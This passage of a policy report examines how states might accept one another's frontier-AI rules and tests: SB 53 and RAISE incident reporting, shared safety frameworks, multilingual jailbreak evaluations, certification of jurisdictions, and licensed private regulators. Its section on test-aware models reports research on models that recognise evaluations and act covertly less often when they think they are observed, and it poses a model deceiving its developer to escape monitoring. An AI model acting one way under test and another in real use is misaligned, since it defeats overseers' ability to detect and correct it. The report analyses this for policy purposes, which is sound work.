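California's SB 53 comes closer to accepting another government's rules. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, puts the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

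The developer may be able to meet this duty by following a federal rule instead. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it works like this:

1. The Office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
2. The developer declares that it will comply by following the federal document.
3. As long as it does so, it counts as complying with California's reporting duty.
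4. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.
5. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, the Office must withdraw the designation.

This is a finding of equivalence, made by one side and open to revision. It has stronger safeguards than the recognition of a headlamp approval under the 1958 Agreement, where the receiving country can block a faulty lamp but cannot punish its maker for breaking the granting country's conditions. California can enforce the federal standard itself. It could even enforce federal guidance that is voluntary everywhere else, once a developer had chosen to rely on it.

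But California could lose information, because the federal rule doesn't have to require a report to the state. A laboratory in San Francisco might report an incident only to federal officials.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. California could designate federal guidance instead, if the guidance sets a strict enough reporting standard, but it does not seem to have designated anything.

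### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's clause almost word for word but adds a reporting requirement. A developer that relies on a federal rule must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, calls this difference a marked departure. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a developer establishes that one of its models has been deceiving it to escape monitoring, in a way that greatly increases the danger of a catastrophe. The developer must report this to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 16 March. Both states ask for the date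 of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from internal use of the model. The developer could therefore meet both requirements by sending the same report to both offices by New York's deadline.

If a federal rule set a five-day deadline, California could designate it because it would be stricter than the state's own 15-day deadline. New York, which allows three days, probably could not, unless its officials were willing to call five days substantially equivalent to three. A federal rule would therefore probably have to meet New York's deadline to replace both reports.

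Neither state accepts the other's law in this way. The clauses cover only federal rules, and New York's law says its duties apply in addition to those in any other law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 is not explicitly limited to companies based in California. Any large developer with customers in both states should expect to have to comply with both laws.

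### One safety framework for several laws

Both states also require large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework that sets out how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The states have nearly harmonized this requirement by copying. New York's list of ten topics follows California's, and its bill repeats a passage about developers taking "due care" from the findings in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The wording still differs slightly, since SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A framework specific enough for New York should satisfy California, but a vague one written for California might fail in New York.

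Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds independent audits from January 2028, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that safety frameworks are one of four measures that recur in American and foreign rules for these models.

In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. It asks for a framework too, but covers more:

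| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations in training | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Main risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, loss of control | The same | Similar risks, plus harmful manipulation of people |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
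| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A company can write one framework that covers every topic on all three lists. This applies the strictest common behavior again, this time to a document.

A single framework creates a legal risk, though. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If a developer uses its single public framework to promise outside testing for manipulation, as a way to satisfy EU rules, New York could fine it for breaking that promise even though New York law does not require the testing. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer separate or vaguer documents.

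Authorities can also reach different judgments on the same document, because each decides for itself whether the framework is good enough and whether the company has followed it. According to the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, even signing the EU's own code creates no presumption that a company complies with the law in the EU, though companies may rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate.

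### Whether test results carry over

Regulators who want to rely on one another's tests need to know whether a test gives the same result when someone else runs it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led body with contributors from several continents, calls for safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence. It examined 24 countries and found most of them weaker at evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. Such countries would gain the most from using others' results but would also be the least able to judge them.

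The best evidence comes from a group of government institutes that test advanced AI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the group's second joint exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

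The teams worked in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They evaluated more than 6,000 newly translated prompts designed to draw out five kinds of failure: breaches of privacy, help with violent crime, help with nonviolent crime, infringement of intellectual property, and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model both judged the answers.

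The safeguards varied in strength across languages and kinds of harm. An approval based on English prompts would therefore be little evidence of how safe the model is for someone who writes in Telugu. This is a reason for a receiving country to test the model in at least its own languages, much as a French authority might want to see how a German-approved car performs on French roads.

The AI judge and the human reviewers also sometimes disagreed, and the judge's reliability varied. The participants asked for clearer instructions for the human reviewers and for translations that fit the local culture. A literal translation can spoil a test, for example by asking for a type of identity number that the country doesn't issue.

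Such disagreements can decide whether a model passes. For example, a model might give 60 truly unsafe answers out of 1,000 when the limit is 50.

| | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 48 of 60 | 28 of 940 | 76 | Fail |
| Evaluator B | 36 of 60 | 9 of 940 | 45 | Pass |

Both evaluators look at the same answers and apply the same limit. If their countries recognize each other's results, the company will go to evaluator B.

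A set of 6,000 prompts, spread evenly, has about 120 for each kind of harm in each language. If a model fails 10% of 120 prompts, its true failure rate could plausibly be between 5 and 15%. A sample of that size can identify a badly protected language but is too small for enforcing a precise limit.

The network's third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, rather than what the results showed about the models. That is sensible for such a new field, but it means the institutes were not yet offering results that another government could rely on.

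### Models that recognize tests

A reliable laboratory can still be misled if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked several models which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of humans and 0.5 for guessing. Companies have since replaced that model with more capable ones.

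A model's ability to tell a test from real use does no harm unless the model then acts differently. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that some models do, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. These became rarer when the researchers made models more aware that they were in a test, and more common when they made them less aware. Because the researchers changed the models' awareness themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

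This clearly resembles Volkswagen's defeat devices, but somebody at Volkswagen decided to install the software. A model may pick up this behavior in training without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it. In that case, a law against defeat devices would punish nobody, and inspectors would find no plan in the company's records.

Accepting another country's checks makes the consequences worse when a model can recognize a test. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of recognizing any one test, and hides a dangerous tendency when it does. If five countries each ran their own test, and the chances of recognizing them were independent, the model would pass all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If four countries accepted the fifth's result, it would enter all five markets 80% of the time. Real tests resemble one another, so separate testing would help less than this calculation suggests,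 and running the same public test five times would not help at all.

Keeping test questions secret also conflicts with building trust between authorities. A receiving authority will want to see the questions before it relies on the result. But the more people have the questions, the more likely the questions are to end up on the internet and in the next model's training data.

Recognition could free up money for better tests. Five small authorities might each be able to afford only a questionnaire, but together they could pay for one long examination with unpublished tasks and access to the model's internal workings. That seems a good reason to pool testing, as long as the authorities that don't run the examination keep watching how the model behaves after release. American incident rules help a little with this monitoring. New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model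 using deception to get around its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke deception. If a model behaves well in tests but deceives its developer in real use, the developer would have to report the deception if it notices.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Members of the 1958 Agreement accept one another's approvals largely on trust. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed checking the authorities themselves. States would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, that meet them. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to them.

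The plan borrows from civil aviation, among other fields. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation authorities, not individual foreign airlines, against international standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Such a rating gives a government a strong reason to fix its regulator, because every airline in the country presses it to do so. It also penalizes well-run airlines for their government's failings.

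The diesel scandal showed that nobody above the national authorities was checking how well they did their work. Certification would address this problem for AI. It would also limit approval shopping, since a lax authority could cause its whole country to lose access to foreign markets.

The trade sanction looks harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An airliner has to land somewhere, and officials can check it there. But a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump using an AI model from an uncertified country, and a downloaded model doesn't pass through a border post. Limits on chips would be easier to enforce, because chips are physical and few companies make the most advanced ones.

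A more basic difficulty is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Mexico could not ignore the FAA, but an international organization that refused to certify either of these two countries would be asking its other members to give up a large share of the world's AI products. Those members would be tempted to lower the standard so that both could be certified. Trager and colleagues expected the scheme to develop as governments came to agree on the risks and on minimum standards. Such agreement is imaginable for weapons or loss of control, but much harder to imagine for political speech, where one government would regard another's minimum standard as censorship.

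### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would let private regulators work across borders. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to voters. Under their plan, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw their licenses.

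The same private regulator could hold licenses from several governments, so one examination could count in all their markets. Each government would still set its own goals and issue its own license, so it would not have to trust a foreign authority. Faveri and colleagues write that companies don't know which firms to hire to check their compliance, a practical problem the plan would also help with.

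One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient private regulator, since they would pick and pay their own examiners, as Europe's carmakers did. Hadfield and Clark would have the government prevent this by judging private regulators on their results. The laboratories that tested diesel cars were not judged this way, since they only had to carry out a fixed procedure correctly.

How well this works depends on whether the government can see the results, which it can for frequent harms. If one regulator's clients leak personal data three times as often as another's, a year of records will show the difference. Records reveal much less about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a careless regulator oversees ten companies, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, while a careful one keeps the chance at 0.1%. There is a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the careless regulator's clients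 will go five years without a catastrophe. Its record would then look as good as its competitor's, and it would probably charge less.

For such risks, the government would have to examine the private regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and these may give an early idea of how difficult this is, because state officials will have to decide how much to trust an auditor's favorable report.
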